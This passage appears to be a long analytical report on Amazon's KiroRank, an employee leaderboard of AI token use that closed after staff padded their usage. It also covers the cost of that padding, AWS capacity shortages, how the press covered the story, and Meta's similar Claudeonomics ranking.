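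The badges could reach a wider audience than the ranking. Awards in PhoneTool, Amazon's internal directory, appear alongside an employee's name, according to Mediaweek. Someone looking up a colleague could therefore see an award for using AI without ever having opened KiroRank. The reports do not say how much use earned a badge, and none mentions a cash prize or any other reward.

### What employees told 404 Media

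The employees who admitted cheating spoke to Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media. The most detailed account comes from an employee who deliberately climbed the ranking after management said in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. The employee said workers could automate their prompts to generate large amounts of AI activity unrelated to their jobs. The employee kept refining the method to generate more activity, and called this "the most fun I've had at work".

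The criticism in the review explains why this employee began, but probably not why they went so far. Asking Kiro for help with some real work each day would presumably have satisfied a manager who thought the employee used AI too little. They seem to have carried on because improving the automation was an enjoyable engineering problem and the score showed whether each change had worked.

The manager may never have looked at KiroRank. Managers had other sources, including the Clarity system, and the published account does not specify which figures, if any, came up in the review.

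404 Media also quotes the employee as guessing that they were not the only one "gaming the system to make the number go up". From a manager's tone in a meeting, the employee also guessed that people inside Amazon were already discussing the waste the program caused, and a senior vice-president soon said much the same to staff.

404 Media withheld the exact methods to protect its sources, according to Mediaweek. That is sensible, since Amazon might be able to search its records for an unusual pattern of prompts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the methods would have worked or estimating how many tokens they used. The employees' basic admission is credible because they had little to gain from confessing to something that could get them fired. Their accounts of how well they did are less reliable, because people who enjoy beating a system may exaggerate their success.

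In a later article about a similar ranking at the software company Salesforce, 404 Media wrote that Amazon employees had cheated "sometimes to score better on performance reviews". The published details only partly support this. They connect one employee's cheating to a review that came before it, and they don't include whether the employee's next review was any better.

### How it ended

The Financial Times reported the closure on Thursday, May 28. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon had notified workers that week, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Lichtenberg dates the closure to May 29, but the Financial Times had already described the service as offline by then.

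Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who had co-signed the memo recommending Kiro six months earlier, spoke to employees about the ranking in the same week. People who heard him told the Financial Times he said that the ranking's creators had "good intentions", but that it had pushed up costs because workers padded their token consumption. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said. In Mint's longer version of the quotation, he also asked staff to use AI to solve customer and business problems and "to innovate". HCAMag reports that he wanted them to stop concentrating on usage and build better products.

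Treadwell was warning staff against the habit that Denny, the software engineer in the retail business, had described to the Guardian in March. Denny had blamed the habit on managers' enthusiasm, but Treadwell is not reported to have said that managers encouraged it.

His remarks are the closest Amazon's leadership has come to acknowledging that employees had inflated their numbers. They reached the public second-hand, and Amazon did not repeat them in its written statement. Another Amazon manager, Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for AI agents at AWS, told Lichtenberg that tokenmaxxing meant "burning tokens to do tasks that may not really be needed" to rise in a ranking. But he was explaining how the term differs from another, and did not say he had seen colleagues do it.

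Amazon gave a more positive reason in its internal notice about the closure. It said the dashboard and awards had existed to "create awareness about what AI can do to help accelerate development work", and that the project had reached its goal because so many people were now familiar with the tools.

Several employees did not believe this was the full explanation. They told 404 Media they suspected Amazon had closed the ranking because it was easy to cheat and encouraged wasteful, expensive use of AI. One of them, quoted by Tech Newsday, theorized that management wanted "to crack down on incentivizing overconsumption".

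In a statement to the press, Amazon called the ranking a beta dashboard that "was not a formal or approved tool" and said it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake".

### Do the explanations conflict?

The notice and Treadwell's remarks are compatible. A ranking meant to make employees aware of AI becomes less useful once most of them know about AI, but the pointless tasks they run to climb the ranking still cost money. Amazon could reasonably have closed it in May for both reasons.

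Treadwell's reason is still the more convincing of the two. He had promoted Kiro, so it was awkward for him to tell staff that a ranking based on it had wasted money, and he had no obvious motive to invent the problem. The notice also does not explain the timing. Kiro's use had been growing for months, and nothing in the published part suggests that it passed a threshold in the last week of May. The Financial Times had reported the padding about two weeks earlier, so embarrassment may have played a part, though nobody at Amazon is reported to have given bad publicity as a reason. Embarrassment may also have played a part at Meta, which according to heise online stopped a similar employee-built ranking in April after press reports about it.

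The employees' suspicion largely matches what Treadwell said, but it adds little to the evidence because some of them may have heard or read his remarks before they spoke to Maiberg. The Financial Times had reported the remarks a few days before 404 Media published its article.

The statement that KiroRank was unapproved does not explain the closure, since Amazon could have approved the tool if that had been the only problem. The statement does make the company look less responsible for the ranking, but it fits awkwardly with the notice, which 404 Media calls Amazon's official announcement and which counts the project as a success. The reports do not say who wrote the notice. If senior management did, Amazon was claiming credit internally for a project it disowned publicly. If the employees who built KiroRank did, they would naturally have wanted to end on a good note, and the company could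 still say it had never approved the tool.

Amazon denied that KiroRank was meant to promote AI "for usage's sake", and Treadwell also called the builders' intentions good. The denial is about intent, so it can be true even though the ranking did encourage usage for its own sake. A badge for activity encourages people to be more active, and they can earn it without learning anything about what AI can do.

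Mediaweek and Tech Newsday paraphrase another part of Amazon's reply differently. According to Mediaweek, the company said that it did not track teams' use of AI tools, while according to Tech Newsday, it said only that it did not track employees' use as a performance metric. Mediaweek's version is hard to reconcile with Clarity, or with Amazon's acknowledgment in the same reply that it measured token use to understand costs. Tech Newsday's version is closer to what Amazon had said before and is probably more accurate.

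Later articles often made the cause sound more official than it was. Mint wrote that Amazon closed the ranking "after concluding" that it pushed staff to inflate their activity, and Business Today wrote in *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive* that the company acted "after finding" that employees were gaming it. Treadwell's remarks make this likely, but Amazon has published no such finding.

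One worker said that many of the comments under the closure announcement asked for KiroRank's return. Tech Newsday takes this as a sign that some people had enjoyed the competition, which is plausible given how much fun the employee with the automated prompts had. But the commenters could also have been honest heavy users who were proud of their badges, or people who found it useful to see who knew Kiro well. 404 Media's *Sloppenheimer* (2026) describes a Slack channel for memes where other employees joked about Amazon's failed attempt to motivate them to use AI effectively.

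### Was this the leaderboard in the May 12 report?

The May 12 article mentioned token leaderboards and the team-wide statistics that Amazon had restricted to the employees themselves and managers, but it did not name KiroRank. None of the published reports establishes that KiroRank was the leaderboard in that story.

The best reason to think that KiroRank was separate from the team-wide statistics is that Amazon had restricted access to those statistics by May 12, while an employee described KiroRank as widely accessible when it closed more than two weeks later. If they were the same page, either the restriction did not work or the employee was describing access earlier in the spring.

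Maruccia's *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers* describes the restriction differently, saying that Amazon limited the statistics to "internal staff only", which would still allow a ranking open to the whole company. The Financial Times's version is more reliable. The statistics were already internal, so the limit Maruccia describes would have restricted almost nothing, and Maruccia also writes that Amazon was encouraging employees to inflate their usage, which the Financial Times did not report.

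The reports also suggest that there was more than one system. According to the May 12 article, Amazon did the tracking, while a group of employees built KiroRank. Amazon called KiroRank "one of the internal dashboards", so there were others. One may have been the team dashboard that the Guardian viewed in March, which would fit the description of team-wide statistics better than a ranking of individuals does.

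Some details still suggest a link between KiroRank and the first story. Both Financial Times articles describe employees giving AI agents unnecessary work to raise a score. The first says they used MeshClaw, which Amazon's engineers had built on top of Kiro, so an agent running in MeshClaw may have counted as Kiro activity and raised its owner's rank on KiroRank. The May 12 article also mentioned more than one leaderboard, and KiroRank could have been one of them even if the restricted statistics were something else. A newspaper might well say that Amazon was tracking tokens even though some of its employees had made the page that did so.

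Another possibility is that employees built KiroRank because Amazon had hidden the other figures and they missed comparing themselves with colleagues. The dates allow for this, since Amazon described the ranking as recent in late May, two weeks after the Financial Times described the restriction as recent. No one involved is reported to have given this reason.

Whichever version is right, managers could still see how much AI their staff used after KiroRank closed. Mint reports that Amazon continued to measure tokens and let individual teams decide how to track their own use. According to HCAMag, the company had adopted a different measure, "normalised deployments", for evaluating AI tools. Employees who had padded their counts to beat colleagues on KiroRank no longer had a reason to do it, but those who had done so because a manager thought they used AI too little might still have felt safer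 with a high number.

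## What the extra use cost Amazon

Dave Treadwell told staff that the pointless tasks had raised Amazon's costs, but neither he nor the company has published a figure. HCAMag reports that Amazon had to pay for the computing capacity these tasks used, but it gives no amount.

Amazon tracks token use to measure costs, according to Business Insider's *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). But to calculate how much employees spent gaming the leaderboard, it would also have to look at what each agent was doing and perhaps guess why an employee had started it.

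Amazon seems to have trouble working out the cost of even its legitimate AI work. "It's difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs," a senior employee told the Financial Times in July, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*. The newspaper was reporting on AI projects that had gone over budget for reasons unrelated to any ranking. In the largest case, Amazon spent $1.8 million using one of Anthropic's Claude models to match author details with product listings. The project failed and ran 860 percent over budget, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. TechSpot lists two smaller overruns, of about $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a project to speed up deliveries. Amazon called the cases "small, isolated examples".

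These were real projects, so they do not count toward the cost of the gaming. But if an overrun of more than $1.5 million can go unnoticed for five months, a few employees' pointless agents could easily go unnoticed too.

### What a pointless token uses up

Amazon's cost per token is harder to define than most companies' because it owns data centers. It has already paid for the chips in them, so running an employee's agent on a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than the electricity. If the agent uses a chip that a customer is waiting for, Amazon also loses what the customer would have paid.

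Amazon may also owe the model's developer a fee. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, according to Slashdot, and MeshClaw runs on top of Kiro, so much of the extra use probably ran on Claude. None of the reports gives Amazon's terms for using these models internally.

Agents also need ordinary processors, or CPUs. The AI model mostly runs on specialized chips, but when an agent opens a file or tests some code, a CPU usually does the work. *The CPU comeback is upon us* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes an AMD vice-president as saying that seven of the eight stages in realistic agent systems run entirely on CPUs. AMD sells CPUs, but an Intel researcher and Euijun Chung, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, describe the process similarly in the same article. Chung says that each time an agent uses a tool, a CPU has to convert the whole accumulated text into tokens again. A pointless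 agent task could therefore take up both specialized chips and CPUs, which are scarce.

### A rough estimate

The most useful public figure for the cost of heavy use comes from the company Writer, whose heaviest reported user spent more than $50,000 on almost 11 billion tokens in a month, or about $4.50 per million tokens. Writer's chief executive, May Habib, gave the figures to the Wall Street Journal and acknowledged that people could manipulate the measure and that some of the use was worthless, according to Infobae (2026).

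At that rate, the 50-step agent task described earlier, which sends a model 3.45 million tokens, costs about $16. If an employee ran 200 such tasks a month, or roughly ten every working day, the tasks would cost about $3,100.

Amazon's actual cost could be quite different. Fortune (2026) gives $5 per million tokens as the price of the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. At that price, the task would cost about $17. If the supplier used prompt caching and charged a tenth of its normal price for the 97 percent of the input that is repeated, the task would cost about $2.25 at the Opus rate, and 200 of them about $450. The Writer figure is for use of Writer's own platform, so it may reflect what Writer charges customers more than what the tokens cost Writer.

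The larger uncertainty is how many employees were doing this. At $3,100 each, 50 employees would cost Amazon $155,000 a month and 1,000 would cost $3.1 million. The failed author-matching project cost as much as about 580 such employees would in one month. KiroRank may have existed only for weeks, so multiplying these monthly figures by twelve would probably overstate the total cost.

Amazon's behavior suggests that the cost was irritating but manageable. Amazon said in its October memo that tokenmaxxing is at odds with frugality, one of the company's leadership principles. But a spokesperson told CNBC that Amazon has not capped employees' tokens. Microsoft, by contrast, gave each of its divisions a token budget in July. It is also possible that the waste was considerable but Amazon did not want to ration tools it was urging people to use.

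### Shortages at AWS

AWS was short of computing capacity well before anyone reported that employees were padding their AI use. In 2025, Epic Games took a $10 million Fortnite project to Google's cloud because AWS could not give it high enough limits on tokens or requests. Other customers' long waits for higher limits delayed at least $52.6 million in sales. These figures come from a Business Insider report retold in CNews' *Клиенты облаков Amazon бегут к клиентам из-за нехватки мощностей* (2025).

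The shortage continued in 2026. In his annual letter to shareholders, which Amazon (2026) summarized on its website, Andy Jassy wrote that capacity constraints were leaving "unserved demand". By October he described 2026 as sold out and 2027 as "largely sold out", according to The Hans India's *AWS capacity sold out for 2026, much of 2027 already booked* (2026). Jassy has a reason to emphasize demand because he is spending heavily on data centers, so the delayed sales in 2025 are stronger evidence of a shortage than his statements.

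More chips alone would not have solved the problem. Emails from August show that AWS expected to receive $5 billion worth of AI servers that month before the sites for them were ready, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), which retells another Business Insider report. People with direct knowledge said some data centers had room for more servers but no electricity to run them. Amazon denied that AWS lacked an overall plan for deploying the equipment. If the employees were right, pointless tasks were occupying chips that had electricity, which was scarcer than the chips themselves.

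The task would not necessarily have taken that chip from a large customer. Jassy said Amazon had sold the big blocks of capacity in advance but always kept some for customers who buy computing as they need it. Padding probably competed for capacity mainly with those customers, or with useful work by other Amazon engineers.

The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* comes close to linking employees' own use to the shortage. One person with knowledge of a May meeting said AWS leaders told engineers there to save capacity however they could, including on AI chips, so that there would be enough for customers. An engineer said that getting some servers now took a few days instead of a few hours. Another person said AWS also gave teams deadlines for reducing their computing use.

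AWS disputed that its operations had changed and said it was still meeting "the overwhelming majority" of internal and external needs. A spokesperson also called the claims about its server rental service inaccurate, according to 聯合新聞網's *CPU算力有多缺*.

The meeting was in the same month that Amazon closed KiroRank, but The Information mentions neither the ranking nor pointless tasks. The main saving it describes came from engineers shutting down virtual development servers they no longer needed. None of the published reports links the pointless tasks to a lost sale, a delayed project or a measured shortage. AWS was already turning away work in 2025, so the tasks cannot have caused the shortage, although they may have made it slightly worse.

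### Did the padding distort demand?

A company that mistakes pointless use for real demand could build too many data centers, which would cost far more than the wasted tokens. Amazon said in February that it planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and raised the figure to $220 billion in July, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026). The total also covers robots and satellites. In the 12 months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than the cash its business generated, and Jassy expects to invest "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

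Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily to pump up internal usage* (2026) argues that padding makes the case for this spending less reliable. The big cloud companies tell investors that customers use new AI capacity as fast as the companies can install it. Their own developers use some of that capacity, and their use appears alongside paying customers' use in the data that guide orders for chips and power. The article accepts that more businesses are adopting AI, but is concerned about token use per user, which is easy to inflate and could fall once employers stop rewarding it.

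Padding by Amazon's own staff can explain very little of the $200 billion, though the argument is reasonable in principle. Amazon announced the plan in February, when it had only recently begun tracking tokens, and it attributed the later increase to the price of memory chips. Jassy says in his letter that Amazon usually pays for land, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. He also says customers had already committed to a "substantial portion" of the AWS capacity Amazon was paying for in 2026. OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion.

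Whether the pointless tasks could mislead a planner also depends on how many employees ran. Amazon's AI business was bringing in more than $25 billion a year by the summer, or over $6 billion a quarter, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). A thousand employees each running 200 pointless tasks a month would use about $9 million worth of tokens a quarter, or 0.15 percent of that quarterly revenue. If all 39,000 employees who had adopted MeshClaw by August did the same, they would use about $360 million worth, or nearly 6 percent. That would be enough to mislead a planner, but nothing in the reporting suggests that pointless use was anywhere near that common.

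AWS's growth also did not slow after KiroRank closed. Amazon employees' idle agents don't count toward AWS's sales or its backlog, which is work that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet delivered. Sales grew 37 percent in the second quarter and 39.3 percent in the third. The backlog rose from $496 billion at the end of June to $578 billion three months later, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

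Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, made a related point to Roytburg on the day of the first Financial Times report. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of more than $70 billion a year, which Luria called "real economic activity" because consumers and businesses were paying for access to their models. He did not think the big cloud companies accounted for a disproportionate share of that revenue. They employ many programmers who use AI, but so do other companies.

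Luria worried about what he called "circular activity", in which the big technology companies invest in their own suppliers and customers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which buys computing from AWS and whose models Amazon's employees use. If Amazon pays Anthropic for those employees' tokens, even pointless use adds to Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic's rising value has added billions to Amazon's profits. But the sums from pointless use would be tiny compared with the investments, and Luria's concern would remain even if every Amazon employee used AI sensibly.

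Usage figures are easier to distort than sales. Jassy told investors that use of Kiro had tripled between the first and second quarters. The second quarter, from April to June, included the weeks when employees were padding their counts. CRN does not report how Amazon measured this growth or whether the figure included the company's own staff. If it did, this is the figure given to investors that the padding most likely inflated, although Kiro was also gaining outside customers.

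Padding by outside customers could matter more to Amazon than padding by its own staff. A company whose employees inflate their token counts still pays its supplier, so their pointless tasks are indistinguishable from real demand in AWS's sales. Customers are paying, as Luria pointed out, but they may want fewer tokens once they stop ranking employees by token use. Jassy said customers usually contract for AI capacity for at least five years, which would delay the effect on Amazon, perhaps until those contracts came up for renewal.

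## How workers, analysts and the press reacted

Most commentators treated the pointless tasks as waste, but they disagreed about whether Amazon was wrong to push its staff to use AI at all or had only pushed them in the wrong way.

### What commentators made of it

Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst, blamed the incentive. "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for," he told Roytburg on the day of the first Financial Times report. He said that if you tell people they'll succeed by using more of something, of course they'll use more of it. One of the newspaper's Amazon sources had similarly complained that tracking created "perverse incentives".

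Luria's explanation doesn't quite match what Amazon had told its staff, that token counts would not affect their evaluations. Roytburg noted that it wasn't clear whether heavy use earned much more than "brownie points". Employees therefore only suspected much of the incentive, though the employee criticized in a review for using AI too little had stronger evidence.

Luria thinks AI tools are powerful and that the hard part is getting people to use them, so he did not conclude that Amazon should have left employees alone. "Humans are rigid in how they do things," he said, and most won't try something new without an incentive.

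The technology journalist Nicole Kobie argued in TechFinitive's *Amazon employees automate busywork to pretend they’re using AI* that companies don't need to turn AI use into a game, because employees will use AI if it benefits them. She compared the pointless tasks to older ways of looking busy, such as walking around the office with a folder of papers. In her view, someone's AI use is no better a measure of their performance than how often they open Excel.

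Some survey evidence supports both views. In February 2026 the polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees. Among those who never used the AI their employers provided, 46 percent said they preferred to keep working the way they did, according to Kemp in *AI in the Workplace*. This fits Luria's point about habit. But 39 percent did not believe AI could help with their work, and a leaderboard would not make it more useful to them. Ethical opposition to using AI was a reason for 43 percent. The percentages overlap because people could give several reasons.

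Gallup also found that 78 percent of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were frequent users, compared with 44 percent of the rest. Encouragement may increase use, or managers may be keenest on AI in jobs where it is already useful. The gap was about as large for fit with existing systems: 88 percent of people who said AI fitted well with theirs were frequent users, compared with 55 percent of the rest. The Amazon engineers who had campaigned for Claude Code wanted an AI tool without being pushed to use one.

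Evan Conaway of DORA, a Google research program that studies how software teams perform, made the most careful case for rankings but ended up opposing them. About 30 percent of developers in DORA's research trusted AI output only "a little" or "not at all". In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) accepts that a ranking is a fairly low-stakes way to get such people to experiment, and that it may identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues.

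Against this, Conaway cites reports of developers running agents on nonsense projects and of others keeping their best prompts secret so that colleagues couldn't catch up. If people hide their prompts, a ranking meant to spread knowledge of AI would slow its spread. Conaway thinks the drawbacks largely outweigh the benefits and calls individual scores "harmful", but would still consider measuring tokens by team or by type of work. The case for recruiting the heaviest users as teachers also seems weaker after KiroRank, since Amazon might have recruited the employee who automated their prompts.

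The affair may also have been minor. Amazon came closest to saying so when it told Lichtenberg that KiroRank was a beta used by only some employees. The employee who told the Financial Times that "some people are very competitive" about the figures may also have meant a small group. If only a few keen engineers were competing, shutting down one web page would have mostly solved the problem. But at a company of Amazon's size, "some" could still mean thousands.

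Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, discussed token rankings with the journalist Casey Newton in June. According to the summary published with the transcript, *Why Amazon is hiring 11,000 junior employees* (2026), he admitted that such leaderboards were a mistake and said that companies should measure output instead. The summary doesn't quote him on this or make clear whether he meant Amazon's own rankings.

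By July, opinion had turned against tokenmaxxing in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a "summertime backlash" at companies whose AI costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. Vincent Gusdorf, head of AI analytics at the credit rating agency Moody's, told the newspaper, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI."

### Objections to compulsory AI use

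Some Amazon employees had complained about wasteful AI before the company began ranking employees by token use. In late November 2025, more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter to Andy Jassy and his senior team. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published the letter on its website. The signatories accused Amazon of "forcing us to use AI" while investing in a future where it could more easily discard them. They also said they faced higher output expectations, shorter deadlines and "mandates to build AI tools for wasteful use cases".

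The letter's signatories objected to wasteful projects that Amazon had told them to build, whereas employees trying to climb KiroRank invented their own pointless work. But the letter shows that some employees already thought the company was pushing AI into places where it wasn't needed.

One of their demands was for working groups of non-managers with a real say in their units' goals and in "how or if AI should be used". Such a group could have rejected the 80 percent usage target, or at least asked what it was for.

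*More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser called the letter's claim that the company had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false" and answered a question about job cuts by pointing to Beth Galetti's October memo. The article reports no reply to the complaint about being forced to use AI.

The letter is poor evidence of how common that complaint was. The list of signatories later grew to 1,235 Amazon employees, about 0.08 percent of the company's 1.53 million. Many were software engineers, but others were warehouse workers, delivery drivers and Whole Foods cashiers, whom the target for developers never covered. The letter also criticized Amazon's carbon emissions and its work for the military and immigration authorities, so someone could have signed it without objecting to Kiro.

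Surveys reach more people, but their headline figures need context. The most alarming figure came from Writer, the AI company that ranks its own staff by token use. A research firm working with Writer surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026 (Workplace Intelligence, *Case Study*). Of the employees, 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy (Fortune, 2026).

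The survey's definition of "sabotage" included refusing to use AI, deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad, and using AI tools the company hadn't approved. An Amazon engineer who used Claude Code without permission because they wanted better AI might therefore have counted as a saboteur. All the respondents already used AI at work, according to Writer's (2026) announcement, so the survey left out anyone who refused it completely. 86 percent of employees said they had benefited from AI, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*.

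In the same survey, three-quarters of executives said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than real guidance.

In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, more than 54 percent said they had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand, and another 33 percent hadn't used AI at all. Fortune (2026) combined the two groups and concluded that roughly eight in ten workers were avoiding or rejecting the technology. That seems too strong, because the first group could include someone who used AI every day but wrote one difficult email without it, which most people would call good judgment. The figures also don't separate workers whose employers require AI from those who are free to ignore it.

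### Refusing, pretending and enjoying the contest

The testimony is mixed on whether the padding at Amazon was resistance to AI, though Roytburg described the employees as "more resistant" than tokenmaxxers elsewhere.

The clearest refusal in the May 12 report came from the employee who was too worried about security to let MeshClaw run on its own. The newspaper did not describe this employee as padding their usage. Employees who hold back over such worries end up with lower token counts.

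Pretending raises the count. The best description of it comes from an engineer who wrote to the author of The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, and who works at Microsoft, according to Clubic, a French technology site. The engineer was new to the job, did not want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI", and listed three ways of inflating the numbers:

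- asking AI about things the documentation already explains, and getting the answer ten times more slowly;
- having AI prototype a feature the engineer never intends to work on, then throwing the prototype away;
- giving the agent every job, including ones the engineer could do much faster by hand, and watching it fail.

This engineer just wanted a number high enough that nobody would ask about it, so a private dashboard visible only to a manager would have much the same effect as a public ranking.

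The employee who told 404 Media they cheated after management criticized them seems to have been just pretending to comply at first, but that changed once cheating became fun. Anyone who wanted KiroRank back because they missed competing may not have disliked AI.

At least one Amazon employee described using up tokens out of irritation. On May 8, four days before the Financial Times report, they wrote on Blind, a message board for verified employees, that whenever their project manager said something stupid, they launched ten agents to analyze the manager from a pasted Slack conversation. Wilkins, in *Amazon Employees Forced to Hit Quotas on AI Use*, quotes the post as a sign that tokenmaxxing was widespread, "or at least, widely acknowledged". The post may have been a joke, and the quoted part doesn't mention a ranking or a target, but it is one of the few concrete descriptions of a pointless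 AI task at Amazon.

I have not found a survey that measures how many people fake their AI use. The closest is an annual survey by the software company WalkMe, which covered 2,037 working adults in the US in 2026. The share who admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2 percent in 2025 to 28.3 percent, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), though that is different from running an agent for show. The share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own also fell, from 48.7 percent to 32.5 percent. Unlike the Amazon employees who exaggerated their AI use, these workers were hiding it.

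A manager who looked only at token counts might worry about the engineer with a sensible security objection and congratulate the one whose agents were insulting a project manager.

### How the story changed in retelling

Some of the imprecision in later coverage probably began with the Financial Times, whose opening sentence was more definite than what its sources said about their colleagues. Other errors have no basis in its report.

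Maruccia, writing for TechSpot, made the most serious error. He wrote that, according to internal sources, Amazon was "actively encouraging employees to inflate usage metrics", and he suggested that the company was engaged in "questionable accounting practices". The newspaper's sources described pressure to use AI, not a request for inflated figures, and its article did not accuse the company of irregular accounting. Maruccia also wrote that three employees had told the newspaper the metrics were probably inflated. Those three people were its sources for the rollout of MeshClaw, as National Technology News' *Amazon employees giving AI 'unnecessary tasks' to inflate token use* correctly reports.

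Clubic wrote that every needless call to the model triggers a real action in a production system, but an agent can call a model dozens of times while it reads and summarizes a document, and change nothing outside its own record. MeshClaw could release code, but the Financial Times did not report that it had done so in any of the pointless tasks.

Two outlets drew opposite conclusions about performance reviews from the same report. Clubic wrote that employees saw their managers doing the opposite of what Amazon had promised, while TechFinitive wrote that there was "no suggestion" that managers were analyzing the data for evaluations. The employees said that managers were looking at the figures, which is a weaker claim than Clubic's but a stronger one than TechFinitive's.

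The Financial Times did not report any link between token scores and bonuses either. Meta and Shopify were more open about rewarding AI use. Their managers had begun to consider it in performance reviews, according to *More, more, more* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star. A summary that covers several companies can easily wrongly attribute that practice to Amazon.

Smaller changes in wording also altered who was said to have done what. According to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*, employees told the newspaper that they themselves had used MeshClaw to maximize their numbers. TechRadar's *Amazon workers are apparently 'tokenmaxxing' AI platforms to hit arbitrary usage targets* refers first to "some" employees and later to "many". It also calls them "unwilling workers", a poor description of people competing for a higher rank.

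Techyon's *Amazon Terminates Internal AI Leaderboard Following Employee Manipulation* wrongly describes KiroRank as a ranking of AI models that employees had developed, and treats the cheating as a problem of testing models fairly. KiroRank ranked employees by their AI usage. The mistake may have happened because "AI leaderboard" usually means a ranking of models.

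## Meta's token ranking and the case for such rankings

Meta's employees also had a token ranking, which closed about seven weeks before KiroRank did. An employee built it on the company's intranet using company data. It was called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. The Information revealed it on April 6, 2026.

### What Claudeonomics counted

According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), Claudeonomics tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees and listed the top 250. Heavy users earned titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The latter presumably refers to prompt caching, so the ranking may have rewarded at least one habit that lowers costs. Neither Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, made the list.

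A copy of the dashboard showed 60.2 trillion tokens over 30 days, and the total rose to 73.7 trillion before the page closed, according to The State of AI, which summarized The Information's reporting. The lower total works out to about 700 million tokens per employee. The top user reached 281 billion, about 400 times the average. That equals about 81,000 of the 50-step agent tasks described earlier, or nearly two a minute around the clock for a month, which is more work than anyone could have checked.

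Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Company-Wide Race* (2026) estimated that the month's tokens would cost about $900 million at public prices, which works out to $15 per million tokens. At the $5 rate that Munis applied to the top user, they would cost about $300 million. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Meta probably got a discount but could still have paid more than $100 million. Employees also used OpenAI and Google models and Meta's own tools, according to Exame's *Meta transforma uso de IA em disputa interna por produtividade entre funcionários* (2026), so no single price applies to all the tokens. None of these estimates separates tokens used for padding from those used for real work.

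Some Meta employees certainly padded their token counts. According to Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026), employees told agents to make meaningless code changes and used transcription bots to raise their numbers. Engineers at Meta told The Pragmatic Engineer that many developers were running an internal agent similar to OpenClaw with little or no result, and that the top-ranked users were producing throwaway work. Meta staff can read one another's prompts, so these engineers could check what a colleague's agent was doing. The Amazon employees who described their colleagues' padding to the Financial Times are not known to have had such access.

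One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the purpose of the waste was to produce more records of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. The engineer admitted that nobody had said this aloud. This is unlikely to explain the ranking itself, since an employee built it, and records of agents making meaningless changes would be poor training material.

### Who closed it, and when

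Munis reports that the ranking disappeared on Wednesday, April 8, two days after The Information's story, and Shopifreaks also gives Wednesday. The Pragmatic Engineer confirmed the closure one day after the story, but the newsletter may have been counting from a different article. Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* puts the closure in the same week as KiroRank's, which must be wrong, because Munis had already published the news on April 9.

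The accounts also differ on who closed the leaderboard. The Information ran the headline "Meta Shutters Internal AI Token Leaderboard", but the notice it found on the page reads as if the builders wrote it. According to the notice, they had "really enjoyed building this app" and were closing it "for now" because people had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee took the page down "at their discretion" and that the company "did not request this action".

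The notice and Meta's statement agree, so the employee probably did close the ranking. But Meta denied only that it had asked for the closure, and the employee might have seen the need for it without being asked, since the side project had just put the company's AI consumption in the news.

LeadDev gives a more principled reason, that Meta was concerned about rewarding consumption over impact, but the notice mentions only the leak. Some colleagues did object to the waste, and one wrote that the energy use "would be comical if it wasn't so tragic", according to Shopifreaks.

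### Claudeonomics and KiroRank compared

| | Claudeonomics (Meta) | KiroRank (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | One employee, according to Meta | A group of employees |
| What it counted | Tokens, across several companies' models | Activity on Kiro, probably including tokens |
| Reward | A place in the top 250, and titles | A rank, and a badge in the company directory |
| Closed | April 8, by its builder | Last week of May, by Amazon |
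| Reason in the notice | Data had leaked | The project had reached its goal |

Neither notice mentioned padding, but a senior executive at each company raised it separately. According to The State of AI, Bosworth told Meta's staff in an April memo that "nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them". About a month later, Dave Treadwell said much the same at Amazon.

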